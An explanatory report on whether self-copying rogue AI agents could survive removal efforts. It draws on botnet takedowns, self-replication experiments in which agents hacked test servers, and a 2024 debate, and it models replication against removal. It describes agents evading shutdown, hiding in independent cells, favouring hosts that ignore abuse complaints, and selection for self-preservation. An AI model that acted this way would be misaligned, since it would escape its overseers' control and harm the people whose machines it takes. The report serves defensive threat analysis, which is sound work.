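# What botnet and abuse takedowns show about whether rogue AI agents could persist

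## Botnets, takedowns and AI agents that copy themselves

A botnet is a set of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls together without their owners' consent. Each infected machine is called a bot. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and money, and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Police forces, security companies and internet providers try to stop botnets through takedowns. A takedown is an action to disable a malicious network by seizing its servers or domain names, redirecting its traffic, deleting its software or arresting the people who run it.

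AI systems can now carry out long tasks on computers, and in tests some have copied themselves from one machine to the next with nobody guiding them. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers over many steps and is under no person's or organisation's control. There is little direct experience to show whether companies and governments could get rid of such agents if they began to copy themselves. Past takedowns of botnets, criminal hosting and fake accounts are the nearest substitute.

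### How a botnet works

*Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021) describes four parts of a botnet: an operator, the command servers that send the operator's instructions, the bots that carry them out, and the victims who receive the spam or attack traffic.

Building a botnet starts with infecting machines, for example through a malicious file or a factory-set password that nobody changed. The malicious software often spreads from there to neighbouring machines. An operator can also pay others to infect machines, according to *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018). In the classic design, a newly infected machine looks up a domain name to find a command server, then checks back there at intervals for instructions. *Review of Peer-to-Peer Botnets and Detection Mechanisms* (2022) contrasts this with the peer-to-peer botnet, whose machines pass instructions to one another without a central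 command server.

Botnet operators make money by using the infected machines themselves or by renting them out. *Business Model of a Botnet* cites one attack-for-hire service that launched 800,000 attacks in a year and took in about $26,000 a month. The trade has grown since then. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice described four botnets that together included more than three million devices, mostly home routers, web cameras and video recorders (*Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026). Their operators sold access to other criminals.

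The remaining stage is maintenance, which is continual. Antivirus firms learn to recognise the software, owners throw out old machines and police seize servers, so the operator has to write new versions and find new machines. Some of this work can happen automatically. Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, spread by attaching itself to program files, which people then carried between computers on shared drives and memory sticks. Its infections regenerated with no effort from the operator, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped to disable the botnet. In its last eight years Sality mainly delivered a program that replaced the address in a cryptocurrency payment with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates the program's takings at $150,000 or more, which is not much for eight years, but the network cost almost nothing to run.

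### A takedown from discovery to cleanup

Kepner and colleagues say a takedown takes months to years. The work often begins after an attack, such as one that floods a website with traffic. Analysts trace the traffic to the machines that sent it, get a copy of the malware from one of them, and take it apart to learn how it spreads and where it gets its orders. Defenders therefore tend to start late. In the pattern Kepner and colleagues sketch, detection often comes months after the operator sets up the network, and infection continues elsewhere while defenders clean one set of machines.

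Investigators then ask courts, usually in several countries, for permission to seize servers and domain names. They agree on a day for the seizures, because an operator who is warned can move. Once police take the servers and names on that day, bots that try to contact their operators reach a sinkhole instead, a defender's server that cuts infected machines off from their operators and lets defenders count them. Meanwhile, security companies ship updates that recognise the malware. Cleanup comes last and starts from the sinkhole's log, because each address in it leads to a machine that somebody still has to disinfect.

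The Sality operation of 31 August 2026 followed this course, except that there was no command server to seize, so CrowdStrike had to join the peer-to-peer network and redirect the bots from inside it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized domain names in the United States, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe. The department also says that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, began working with internet providers and national response teams to find the owners of infected computers and help them clean up. The operator lost contact with the bots but was apparently still at large, since CrowdStrike ended its account by promising to find whoever it was.

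### Where defenders can act

There are seven places at which defenders can interfere with such a network:

- They can clean the infected machine, by deleting the malicious software and closing the hole it came through. Nothing else actually removes a copy. It is also slow, because owners typically have no idea that their computer is a bot.
- They can seize or disconnect the command server.
- They can take over the domain name, so that bots looking for their operator arrive at a sinkhole.
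- They can complain to the hosting company, whose abuse team (the staff who handle reports of misuse) can suspend the customer. Some companies sell bulletproof hosting, which means that they knowingly ignore or obstruct such complaints.
- They can close an account, for instance with an email, cloud or AI company. The usual answer to this is ban evasion, the return of a banned user through a new or different account.
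- They can block the payment. Botnet income often passes through legitimate institutions, and for that reason researchers have long regarded it as a weak link, as *Master of Puppets* (2015) recounts.
- They can arrest the operator, who is the person most likely to rebuild whatever the other measures destroy.

Large operations combine several of these. In the March 2026 action against the four botnets, American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers while Canadian and German police targeted the operators. Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign by Europol and national police forces, hit three malware services in June 2026. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* that police froze money and servers and cleaned websites.

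Even a combined takedown may not be permanent. One of the three services was StealC, a password-stealing program. Europol and nine countries targeted it again less than five months later, according to Otto (2026), *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. The second operation took 235 servers, according to Zorz (2026), *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of how criminal networks responded to takedowns in 2015 and 2016, describes the general record as mixed. Some operators moved their activity elsewhere, and others carried on in defiance.

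### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, the harness. The model produces a next step, and the harness carries it out on a computer and feeds back the result. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), the application code and the software environment. This definition is sound for agents that copy their own weights but too narrow to cover agents that never handle the weights.

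A self-hosted agent runs its own copy of a model's weights on hardware it can use. The model has to be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, unless someone has stolen the weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into deliberately weak test servers and install copies there. A full copy consisted of the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and the original prompt. In one trial, an agent and its successors crossed three servers in under three hours. Once installed, each copy ran without any outside service. The agents were following instructions and met no defences, so the experiment is evidence that agents can copy themselves under easy conditions, but not that they tend to.

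To keep running, a self-hosted copy needs a machine with a suitable processor, electricity and a network connection. It can rent that machine, which takes money and an account, or hijack one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm (malicious software that copies itself across a network) that hijacks machines. On their test network, it ran open-weight models on machines it had already broken into and used those models to plan further attacks. Landymore (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* that the AI company Anthropic had warned in October 2026 that AI worms able to take over home networks might be only months away.

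An API-dependent agent sends its requests to a model that another company runs, so it needs a working account with that company. (An API is the channel through which one program uses another's service.) The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, written in early 2026 about the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, puts the files that distinguish one such agent from another at about 50 kilobytes of text. Because these files are so small and the harness is free to download, copying an agent is trivial. Keeping the copy running is harder, since it needs a server, an account with a model company and money for both. If one model company bans it, it can switch to another. When the essay appeared, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working for long, so a handful of companies could cut most agents off. They become less able to do so as open-weight models improve.

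Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write out the budget of an agent that pays its own way. Over any chosen period its expected revenue must cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent on hijacked hardware avoids most of these costs, but one that depends on an API and has no sponsor must keep paying them. Qu and colleagues concede that earning money is a weak point for agents. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects, though newer models have very probably passed that figure. They also point out that having money is not enough, since an agent that runs on a single server stops when that server is lost. Copying removes that weakness, provided that new copies appear faster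 than defenders remove old ones.

The table compares a typical botnet with both kinds of agent. The self-hosted agent's size is that of the smallest model that replicated in the tests by Air and colleagues, at two bytes per parameter.

| | Botnet | Self-hosted agent | API-dependent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of program | Small enough to hide inside another program's file | About 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion parameters | About 50 kilobytes of text, plus a free harness |
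| Hardware needed | Almost any computer, router or camera | A server with a powerful graphics processor | Any small server |
| Who repairs the network after damage | The operator | The surviving copies | The surviving copies, while a model company serves them |
| How alike the copies are | Nearly identical in behaviour | Same weights, but prompts and tools can differ | Text files that any copy can rewrite |
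| Source of income | Theft, fraud and rental, all for the operator | Paid work, trading or fraud; little need of it on hijacked machines | Paid work, trading, fraud or donations |

The comparison with botnets is weakest when it comes to repair. A botnet whose operator is in prison has nobody to write the next version. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), when a machine resisted a first attempt by Guan and colleagues' worm, other copies retried it, each with a new attack, and defenders had no central point to switch off.

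A botnet is easier to disable when all its bots work the same way. Every Sality bot followed the same communication rules for twenty years. The operator could not change them, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, so a single method worked against the whole network. Agents that edit their own instructions would become less alike, and a method that disabled one might not work on another. They could still share a weakness if they all ran on one model. If they depended on API access and all bought it from one company, that company could refuse to serve them, which is better for defenders than a shared weakness.

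Defenders have fewer of the seven points of intervention against a rogue agent, because it has no operator to arrest and needs no command server. If the agent is API-dependent, they can still intervene through the hosting company, the account and the payment, although Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. If it is self-hosted on hijacked machines, they can act on little besides the machines and the network connections between them.

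### Three meanings of "persist"

Defenders can try to suppress a population, keeping it small, or eradicate it, reducing it to zero. Whether a network has "persisted" through their efforts depends on which of three outcomes the word refers to.

The weakest form of persistence is the survival of a few dormant copies. The Sality takedown left the malicious software on more than 15,000 machines, with no operator able to reach it. CrowdStrike warns that malware already on those machines remains active, and Sality never needed orders to spread, so these copies are not fully dormant. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a file of weights on an unplugged disk, or 50 kilobytes of text in a forgotten account. Nobody could prove that the last such copy was gone, but a copy does no harm until a person or another program starts it again.

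A small active population is different because it still works, earns and replaces some of its losses. Sality was in this state for years. At its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The 15,000 or so left at the end were about 1.5% of that. The same article links more than 11 million internet addresses to Sality. CircleID cautions that both the million and the 11 million describe historical reach, not the number of computers under active control at the time of the takedown. The same is true of most headline counts of botnets, partly because one machine can use many addresses over the years.

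Most of the alarm is about a growing population of agents, in which copies multiply faster than defenders can find them. Kimwolf, one of the four botnets in the March 2026 operation, went through such a phase. It grew very fast until public disclosure of the flaw it used to spread slowed it down, and rival botnets were soon competing for the same devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). Arguments that nobody could remove rogue agents often support only the weaker claim that some would survive. Qu and colleagues, for example, hold that central control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". If so, defenders couldn't eradicate the agents but might still keep their numbers down. Qu and colleagues reply that even a few such agents could do disproportionate damage.

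## Three views of what the takedown record implies

People disagree about how reassuring past takedowns are when it comes to rogue AI agents. Some expect removal to fail because one surviving copy is enough to start again. Others expect removal to work well enough to keep such agents marginal. A third possibility is that botnets are a poor guide because AI agents differ from them in important ways.

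Much of the debate took place in 2024 in the comments under a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The participants discussed "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an agent obtains resources, copies itself and adjusts to obstacles without help. No AI system could do this reliably at the time, so they argued from analogies and rough estimates.

### The case that removal would fail

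In the 2024 post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at an AI safety centre in Paris, starts from the premise that nobody can take back the idea or the model behind a self-copying agent. The idea is obvious, and if the agent runs on an open-weight model, people will have shared the model file widely before the agent causes any trouble.

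The next premise is that the agent could earn enough to pay for its own spread. To spread, it has to open an account with a cloud company, pay for a machine, install the weights there and start the new copy. Suppose a graphics processor costs $1 an hour. An agent that can earn $1 an hour without interruption covers its own costs, and it can spend anything beyond that on more copies, so growth could be roughly exponential. Segerie expects the number of agents to level off eventually, but thinks they would by then be endemic, like a virus that persists in a population.

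Segerie argues that fully eradicating rogue agents would do far too much harm. Shutting down the internet would halt the deliveries that feed cities, and Segerie thinks even this would not stop an agent that was already running. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough either, since copies could lie dormant on private computers and people could download the model and launch it again. Anything short of full eradication would be temporary, because the agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".

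This last step is weaker than it looks. A stored copy can be restarted, but how far it then spreads depends on the conditions at the time. Defenders may have closed the security holes it used and shut the accounts used to pay for it. A person who downloads and relaunches the model is also an operator whom police can arrest, like an owner who rebuilds a botnet. Segerie also concedes that early versions would probably be very dumb, and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption.

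Hjalmar Wijk gave a more careful version in the comments. Wijk considered rogue agents with money and roughly human ability, in a world much like that of 2024. They would still need to buy or rent processors, keep them running, and avoid the police.

Wijk considers processors the easiest of these. Shops sell gaming cards to anyone, and many companies rent out data-centre chips with hardly any identity checks. If the United States and its allies restricted sales, other countries might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent. A small installation would be hard to find because it draws little power. To limit what police could uncover, the agents could work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, so that discovering one would not expose the rest. Wijk compares them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have historically found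 very difficult to eliminate completely, even when they spent heavily trying.

Insurgents and hackers replace their losses by recruiting, and some are protected by a friendly population or government. Agents would replace losses by copying themselves, which is much quicker but requires a suitable machine for each copy. Their cells might also be less independent than human ones, because copies of one model are likely to make similar choices. Investigators who work out how one cell hides may therefore find the others more easily. Wijk partly anticipates this by requiring that each cell have enough labour to work out its own security.

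Segerie's co-author, Épiphanie Gédéon, is more worried that nobody would try to stop a rogue agent. An agent with no aim except to copy itself could sit quietly on many computers, and people would have little incentive to detect it or fight it thoroughly. Gédéon thinks identity checks at every hosting company are feasible now and would slow an agent's first steps a lot. But these checks help most before the agent has spread.

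Security analysts have since extended the argument to what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction. An operator might lose control of one through sabotage or a chain of failures among several agents, or because it pursued goals its makers never intended. It would then have to maintain its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid shutdown, and adapt as defences changed. An agent that managed all of this could start a self-sustaining population, which the analysts think could be extremely difficult to detect and counter.

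The analysts don't expect this of early systems, though, because a rogue agent would have to support itself and stay focused on its own objectives while others tried to tamper with it or shut it down. They also don't consider defence hopeless. They doubt that any single measure would be reliable, and recommend several at once: slowing the spread of the capability, hardening likely targets, watching for hostile agents, and cutting off computing power and money. Most of these measures are untested against AI agents, so the analysts' pessimism partly reflects how little work anyone has done on defence.

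Qu and colleagues, whose agent pays its own way, argue like Wijk that some agents would survive, which leaves open how many.

### The case that removal would keep agents marginal

The main answer to Segerie came from Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and whose replies are collected in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. Ngo argues that rogue agents would have to live at the fringes of human society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would have to fool the police and survive ordinary public scrutiny as well. Ngo grants that a superintelligent system could do all this, and limits his argument to models from about human level to slightly above it.

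Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that more labour would make the agents easier to detect and shut down. Ngo also argued that it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. Greenblatt doubted that the spending would be easy to stop, because defenders would have to control who can buy or rent a standard server with eight data-centre chips.

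If Ngo is right about detection, the removal rate (the chance per unit of time that defenders find and disable a given copy) rises as the population grows. That would cap the number of agents, but it wouldn't do much against a population that stays small, which is the kind Wijk has in mind. Detection may also depend on what the agents do. Defenders notice purchases, network traffic and complaints from victims, and a thousand agents doing routine freelance work might produce fewer complaints than one sending spam.

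Donald Hobson disputed that the agents would be short of computing power. If AI companies obey the law and the agents steal, he argued, the agents could end up with more than the companies, perhaps by taking over more than 90% of the internet. Hobson made this conditional on the agents being good at hacking, which is a big assumption. Most of the machines they took would also be unable to run a capable model.

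A more recent essay, *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, argues on economic grounds that rogue agents will stay marginal. Firms will be able to start a new AI worker for less than it costs a lone rogue copy to keep itself running, so the rogue copy can't compete for honest work. It can't rely on crime either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies will run their own agents with some of the same advantages of scale. This is a good argument against the agent in Segerie's example, which rents its processor for $1 an hour, but a much weaker one against an agent on hijacked machines, which has almost no costs to cover. The essay itself treats AI-driven worms as more or less inevitable.

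In *AI Replication* (2024), Chris Rohlf approaches the question from computer security. Rohlf begins with an agent's need for computing power, storage, memory and the money to pay for them, and considers three ways an agent could meet it.

Rohlf thinks an agent could probably support itself through legal work, although it could not afford to train a new model. It could earn small payments around the clock, and a single reward for reporting a software flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, enough to rent computing power for several months. Crime pays far more, but it attracts police and security researchers. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million.

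The remaining way is to break into other people's machines, and here Rohlf turns to the history of worms. Until the 2010s they were common, and in the early days of the internet a worm could reach a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours. Rohlf gives several reasons for their decline:

- The flaws that worms relied on became too valuable to waste, since spies and criminals could use them more quietly.
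- Software makers added protections that made remote attacks less reliable, and owners installed security updates sooner.
- Defenders became better at detecting outbreaks, and organised themselves to neutralise worms with sinkholes while they were still spreading.
- The machines on the internet became less alike, so one flaw no longer opened so many of them.

Rohlf adds that agents, like human attackers, cannot see inside remote systems well enough to study them closely. He concludes that autonomous replication is extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model at the time could find and exploit flaws reliably enough.

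That last premise has not held up in tests by Air and colleagues, or in those reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). As a result, not all of the history of worms still supports Rohlf's conclusion. Variety among machines stopped the old worms because each worm carried a fixed set of attacks, but it is a smaller obstacle to an agent that works out a new attack for each machine. Quicker detection and organised sinkholing don't depend on the attacker being simple, although a sinkhole needs some channel to redirect.

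Rohlf also makes a point that weakens the case that rogue agents would remain marginal. Much of the fight against cybercrime relies on the threat of arrest, which is unlikely to deter an AI agent. In Rohlf's words, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Defenders would have to rely on technical removal alone. Rohlf hopes that AI will help them more than it helps attackers, since a model that can find a flaw can also help to fix it. But some places, such as hospitals and regional utilities, have long struggled to keep up with ordinary security practice. The benefit will reach them late, and an agent could persist using only the machines left unpatched.

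### The case that botnets are a poor guide

The third view combines three differences between agents and bots that have come up on both sides. No single author makes the case in full.

A capable AI model needs far more hardware than a bot does. Greenblatt told Ngo that the weights of a future leading model might take up 5 terabytes even when compressed, and so might need eight to twelve servers of eight chips each. Wijk considered a model of about 10 terabytes, spread over 20 such servers, and found that an ordinary data-centre connection between them would be borderline. One running copy of that model would use 160 linked data-centre chips, which are much easier for a defender to find than a hacked doorbell.

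These were guesses about future models, and the agents in the 2026 experiments needed far less hardware. Rohlf notes that an agent could run on less hardware by accepting lower accuracy. Scarce hardware would therefore most limit the cleverest agents, which are also the best able to hide. This advantage for defenders shrinks as smaller models improve.

Self-repair favours the agents. Guan and colleagues point out that patching could halt WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, because it used vulnerabilities chosen in advance. A patch would do less against their own worm, which varies its attacks. But a surviving copy can replace a lost one only if it finds another machine able to run the model, so a shortage of suitable machines would slow repair as well as growth.

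Governments could pay either more or less attention to rogue AI agents than they have to botnets. The first large internet worm, the Morris worm of November 1988, infected about a tenth of all connected computers within a day. Within days, the American defence research agency DARPA had funded a permanent centre to coordinate responses to such incidents. Governments might react at least as strongly to the first AI agents that spread and do serious damage, and put more effort into removing them than they have ever put into a botnet.

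But agents that kept quiet might get less attention than botnets do. One commenter in the 2024 thread knew of no country with a law against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeys the law. Removing such agents would require either the agreement of dozens of countries or cyber operations on foreign soil, and the commenter was not sure governments would see enough of a threat to justify this. If the agents left people alone, there might be no major effort to limit them. The commenter gave about a 60% chance that humanity would respond cautiously, which could include hunting down all autonomous AIs.

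The effect of each difference therefore has to be estimated separately, not combined into a single correction to the botnet record. Scarce hardware suggests that agents would do worse than botnets, self-repair suggests that they would do better, and the effect of official attention depends on how much harm they do and how soon. The estimates will also differ between a self-hosted agent on stolen machines and one that pays for API access.

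### Survival and danger

Part of the disagreement between Segerie and Ngo is not about removal. *Personality Self-Replicators* separates three questions about self-copying agents: how hard they are to prevent, how hard they would be to shut down, and how much harm they would do. People often appear to be answering the second question when they are answering the third.

Wijk argues that rogue agents might be difficult to shut down fully, but is close to Ngo on their numbers. In Wijk's view, the agents would not necessarily acquire 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company, and the skills needed to survive would not by themselves allow a takeover or even significant damage. Wijk also expects that the world could shut the agents out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen as the production of better chips comes under closer control.

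Segerie and Ngo also disagree less than they seem to. Segerie wrote that people might be stuck forever with something like ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody told an agent to destroy humanity. This would be "not existential, but pretty annoying", although some people would die. Ngo replied that harm on this scale is incredibly small beside the benefits of AI and cannot justify talk of a point of no return, but did not insist that such an agent could be eradicated. Segerie conceded that some of the wording had been "a bit too much", but still thought it fair to say that such an agent might be very hard to stop.

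They disagree mainly about how the agents would change over time. Segerie expects selection to act on any population that people can't remove. Copies that resist removal would survive to make more copies, so self-preserving behaviour would become more common, and perhaps the ability to hide as well. Segerie gave a 60% chance that fully adaptable agents would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of human control. Ngo thinks evolution is far too slow to compete with deliberate design. Segerie accepted that but replied that open-source developers would do much of the improving, because better agents would be profitable. Gédéon was unsure whether the agents would become more dangerous or stagnate.

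They also differ over how rogue agents would affect a pause in AI development, since the agents might keep advancing while the companies stopped. Greenblatt guessed that fairly powerful AI systems at large could make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle rogue agents too. He compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something worse. If the United States and China could agree to stop, they could also deal with North Korea.

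Past takedowns can't settle either of these disputes. Botnets don't improve unless people improve them. Sality's bots, for example, followed the same communication rules for twenty years. The record is evidence about whether a network survives a takedown and how large it remains. Size matters to the argument about danger because much of Ngo's reassurance depends on the agents remaining few and poor.

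### The questions on which the views part

In a reply to Claybrough, in *All of Jonathan Claybrough's Comments + Replies*, Segerie named several hard questions that the post had skipped, including whether people would react in time and whether growth would be exponential. Takedowns and bans provide evidence on these and on several narrower questions.

- **Do new copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones?** Segerie's agent grows as long as it earns more than its rent. Ngo expects removal to become easier as the agents multiply, which would stop the growth at some point.
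- **Does a network without a command server resist takedown?** Guan and colleagues think their worm would be hard to interrupt for this reason. Sality had no command server either, and defenders disabled it, though only after many years.
- **What brings a network back after a takedown?** If the surviving machines do it, then Segerie is right to worry about the last copy. If it takes an operator who is still free, agents with nobody in charge would lose the main means by which botnets recover, unless they can do an operator's work themselves.
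- **Can defenders keep suitable hardware away from the agents?** Ngo thinks paying for computing power is the easy step to block. Greenblatt and Wijk think that too many chips are already in circulation.
- **How quickly do hosting companies find and remove abusive customers?** Wijk's cells need only a few companies that ask no questions. For Ngo's constant pursuit to work, most abuse teams have to be reasonably quick.
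- **Do mass account bans last?** The answer matters most for API-dependent agents, and it depends on how often banned users succeed in ban evasion and how long their new accounts survive.
- **Can companies and police in many countries act together?** Wijk expects some countries to keep looser rules than others, and a removal that stops at a border leaves copies on the other side.
- **Do botnets survive because removal is hard, or because defenders have not tried very hard?** Wijk's claim is that rogue agents might outlast even a concerted effort. If most botnets have never faced one, their survival is weak evidence for it.
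- **What has happened when AI agents actually spread, or when people tried to remove them?** Rohlf's 2024 judgement that replication was extremely unlikely rested partly on what models could not yet do, and newer models can do some of it. There are few cases so far, but they involve AI agents themselves and need no analogy with botnets.

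## When copying outruns removal: the model and the measured decay of botnets

A population of copies grows if its replication rate is higher than its removal rate, and shrinks if it is lower. The replication rate is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces per unit of time. Epidemiologists use the same two rates to model diseases that people can catch more than once. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied such a model to computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*.

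### The threshold

Let I be the number of active copies, b the replication rate, d the removal rate and N the capacity, meaning the number of machines that could host a copy. The standard model is:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − dI

The first term is the rate at which new copies appear. Each copy attempts to reproduce at rate b, but only a fraction 1 − I/N of the suitable machines is still free, so growth slows as more machines are occupied. The second term is the removal rate. The model assumes that a cleaned machine becomes available again at once, which is realistic if somebody deletes the software but doesn't fix the vulnerability that let it in.

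While copies are rare, the population changes at a rate of b − d per copy. If b is greater than d, the population grows until new copies and removals balance, at N(1 − d/b) copies. Otherwise it dies out, whatever its starting size. An average copy survives for 1/d days and, while copies are rare, makes b/d new copies in that time, so the population lasts only if b/d is above one.

Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days, so b = 0.1 a day. If copies survive for 20 days on average, d is 0.05, each copy leaves two successors, and half the capacity stays occupied. If defenders cut mean survival to 5 days, d rises to 0.2 and each copy leaves only half a successor. The population then shrinks by about 10% a day, so it takes ln(10,000)/0.1 ≈ 92 days for 10,000 copies to fall to about one. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the chance that no copies are left is 61% on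 day 92 and 97% by day 120.

The threshold in this example is a mean survival of ten days. At 11 days, about 9% of the capacity stays occupied, while at 9 days the population eventually dies out. Defenders who are slightly too slow therefore still suppress the population, and slightly faster removal can eradicate it.

Qu and colleagues use the same threshold for their self-funding agents. Their condition does not include capacity, so it indicates whether the agents would survive but not how many there would be.

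Nobody knows how fast AI agents would replicate outside a laboratory. In the test by Air and colleagues, the pace was roughly one new copy an hour, but the agents met no defences, so the real rate would probably be much lower. If agents did keep up that pace, defenders would have to cut their mean survival to less than an hour to eradicate them. With a mean survival of five days, the agents would occupy more than 99% of the machines they could use. Faster removal would then make little difference unless it were extremely fast, and defenders would do better to reduce the number of machines open to the agents.

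### Copies in safe places

The model has a single removal rate, but in practice some copies are much safer than others. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 copies sit on ordinary machines, where they survive for 5 days on average. The other 500 sit with a hosting company that ignores complaints. They survive for 200 days on average, and the copies they make stay there too. Every copy makes an average of 0.1 new copies a day.

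The average removal rate is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.005, or about 0.19 a day. That is almost twice the replication rate, so the simple model predicts that about one copy will be left after 102 days. What actually happens, as long as there is room to grow, is:

I(t) = 9,500e^(−0.1t) + 500e^(0.095t)

The total falls to about 4,200 by day 15, which defenders could easily mistake for success. By day 31 it is back at 10,000, with nearly all the copies in the safe place. The average removal rate has dropped from 19% to about 1.3% a day, although no abuse team has slowed down. Growth stops only when the copies fill 95% of the safe place. A safe place with room for 1,000 copies would hold 950 indefinitely.

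Averaging the survival times instead of the removal rates gives 14.75 days, which correctly predicts that the population will persist but badly underestimates its growth. This average would be right if new copies landed at random, with only 5% reaching the safe place. The population would then double about every 160 days, compared with about once a week when copies made in the safe place stay there. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether an agent can tell which hosts are safe.

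A trial involving Mirai suggests that removal is this uneven. Mirai is malicious software that spreads among household devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers, often through factory-set passwords. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European internet provider serving several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups. The provider quarantined one group, blocking all but 41 domains and showing a page of cleanup instructions. It emailed instructions to another and told the third nothing for 14 days.

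The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection had disappeared by day 14 and was not detected again for 21 more days. They also followed some of the provider's business customers, who received no notices and were not part of the random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
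| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine helped, and email had no detectable effect. But the groups were small, and the 8% of quarantined customers who remained infected were only three people.

Removal was uneven. With a median of 66 hours and the same removal rate for every infection, about 3% of customers in the group without notice would still have been infected after 14 days. The actual figure was 26%. In the quarantine group, a constant rate would have left almost no one infected. Some of the excess may be reinfection, because the researchers could not tell a device that caught Mirai again from one that had never been clean.

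The infection disappeared anyway for most customers who received no notice, probably because Mirai is usually stored only in a device's working memory, which is cleared when the device restarts. Business equipment tends to stay on, which may be why infections lasted longer there. An AI agent that saved itself to disk could survive a restart, so we can't infer much from the 74% about how quickly such agents would disappear on their own.

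Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why the devices stayed clean. In laboratory tests, most vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within an hour of restarting, one of them in under two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of infection in the five months after the initial tracking period. Around 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, but devices belonging to customers who had received no notification also stayed clean. Contrary to the model's assumption, many cleaned machines did not return to the pool of available hosts.

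### Finding, reporting and acting

Before a copy disappears, somebody has to find it, report it to a company that can act, and wait for that company to do so. For copies that go through all three stages, mean survival is the sum of the delays:

1/d = T(found) + T(reported) + T(acted on)

If b is 0.1 a day, the stages must take less than ten days in total to eradicate the population. If an abuse team takes 12 days to act on a report, no improvement in detection will be enough. If detection takes eight days and the other stages take one day each, halving the detection time saves four days, while halving the abuse team's delay saves only half a day.

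Copies that nobody finds never enter this process. They last until the machine's owner happens to restart or replace it, so being overlooked has the same effect as sitting in a safe place. In the Mirai trial, undetected infections were a much bigger problem than any failure of quarantine. Çetin and colleagues had access to a darknet, a block of unused internet addresses where all incoming traffic is recorded, including scans from infected devices looking for new victims. It recorded about 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's consumer network. The provider acted only on the Shadowserver reports, which covered around 10% of those addresses.

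A device missing from one day's report could still appear in a later one, so the provider did not necessarily miss 90% of infections permanently. But the 92% success rate applies only to customers who had appeared in a report. The number of infected addresses fell from around 150 a day to under 80 by the end of the experiment. We can't tell how much of that fall was due to quarantine, since infections were also disappearing without it.

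Quarantine raises the removal rate and also lowers the replication rate, because an isolated device can't infect others before its owner cleans it. A hosting company could do the same to a self-hosted agent by cutting off the agent's server before investigating. But quarantine also causes trouble for customers. About half of those quarantined called the provider's help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home complained of lost income.

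### Removing many copies at once

The model assumes that defenders remove each copy independently of the others. But when copies share a flaw, one discovery can let defenders remove thousands together. Suppose there are 10,000 copies on 20,000 suitable machines, with a mean survival of 20 days. One action that deletes 99% of them leaves 100 copies, and if nothing else changes, the population is back at 5,000 in about three months. If defenders can repeat the action every month, the population soon dies out, because each month of growth multiplies the survivors by at most 4.5 and each action divides them by 100. Repeating the action works only if the survivors still have the flaw.

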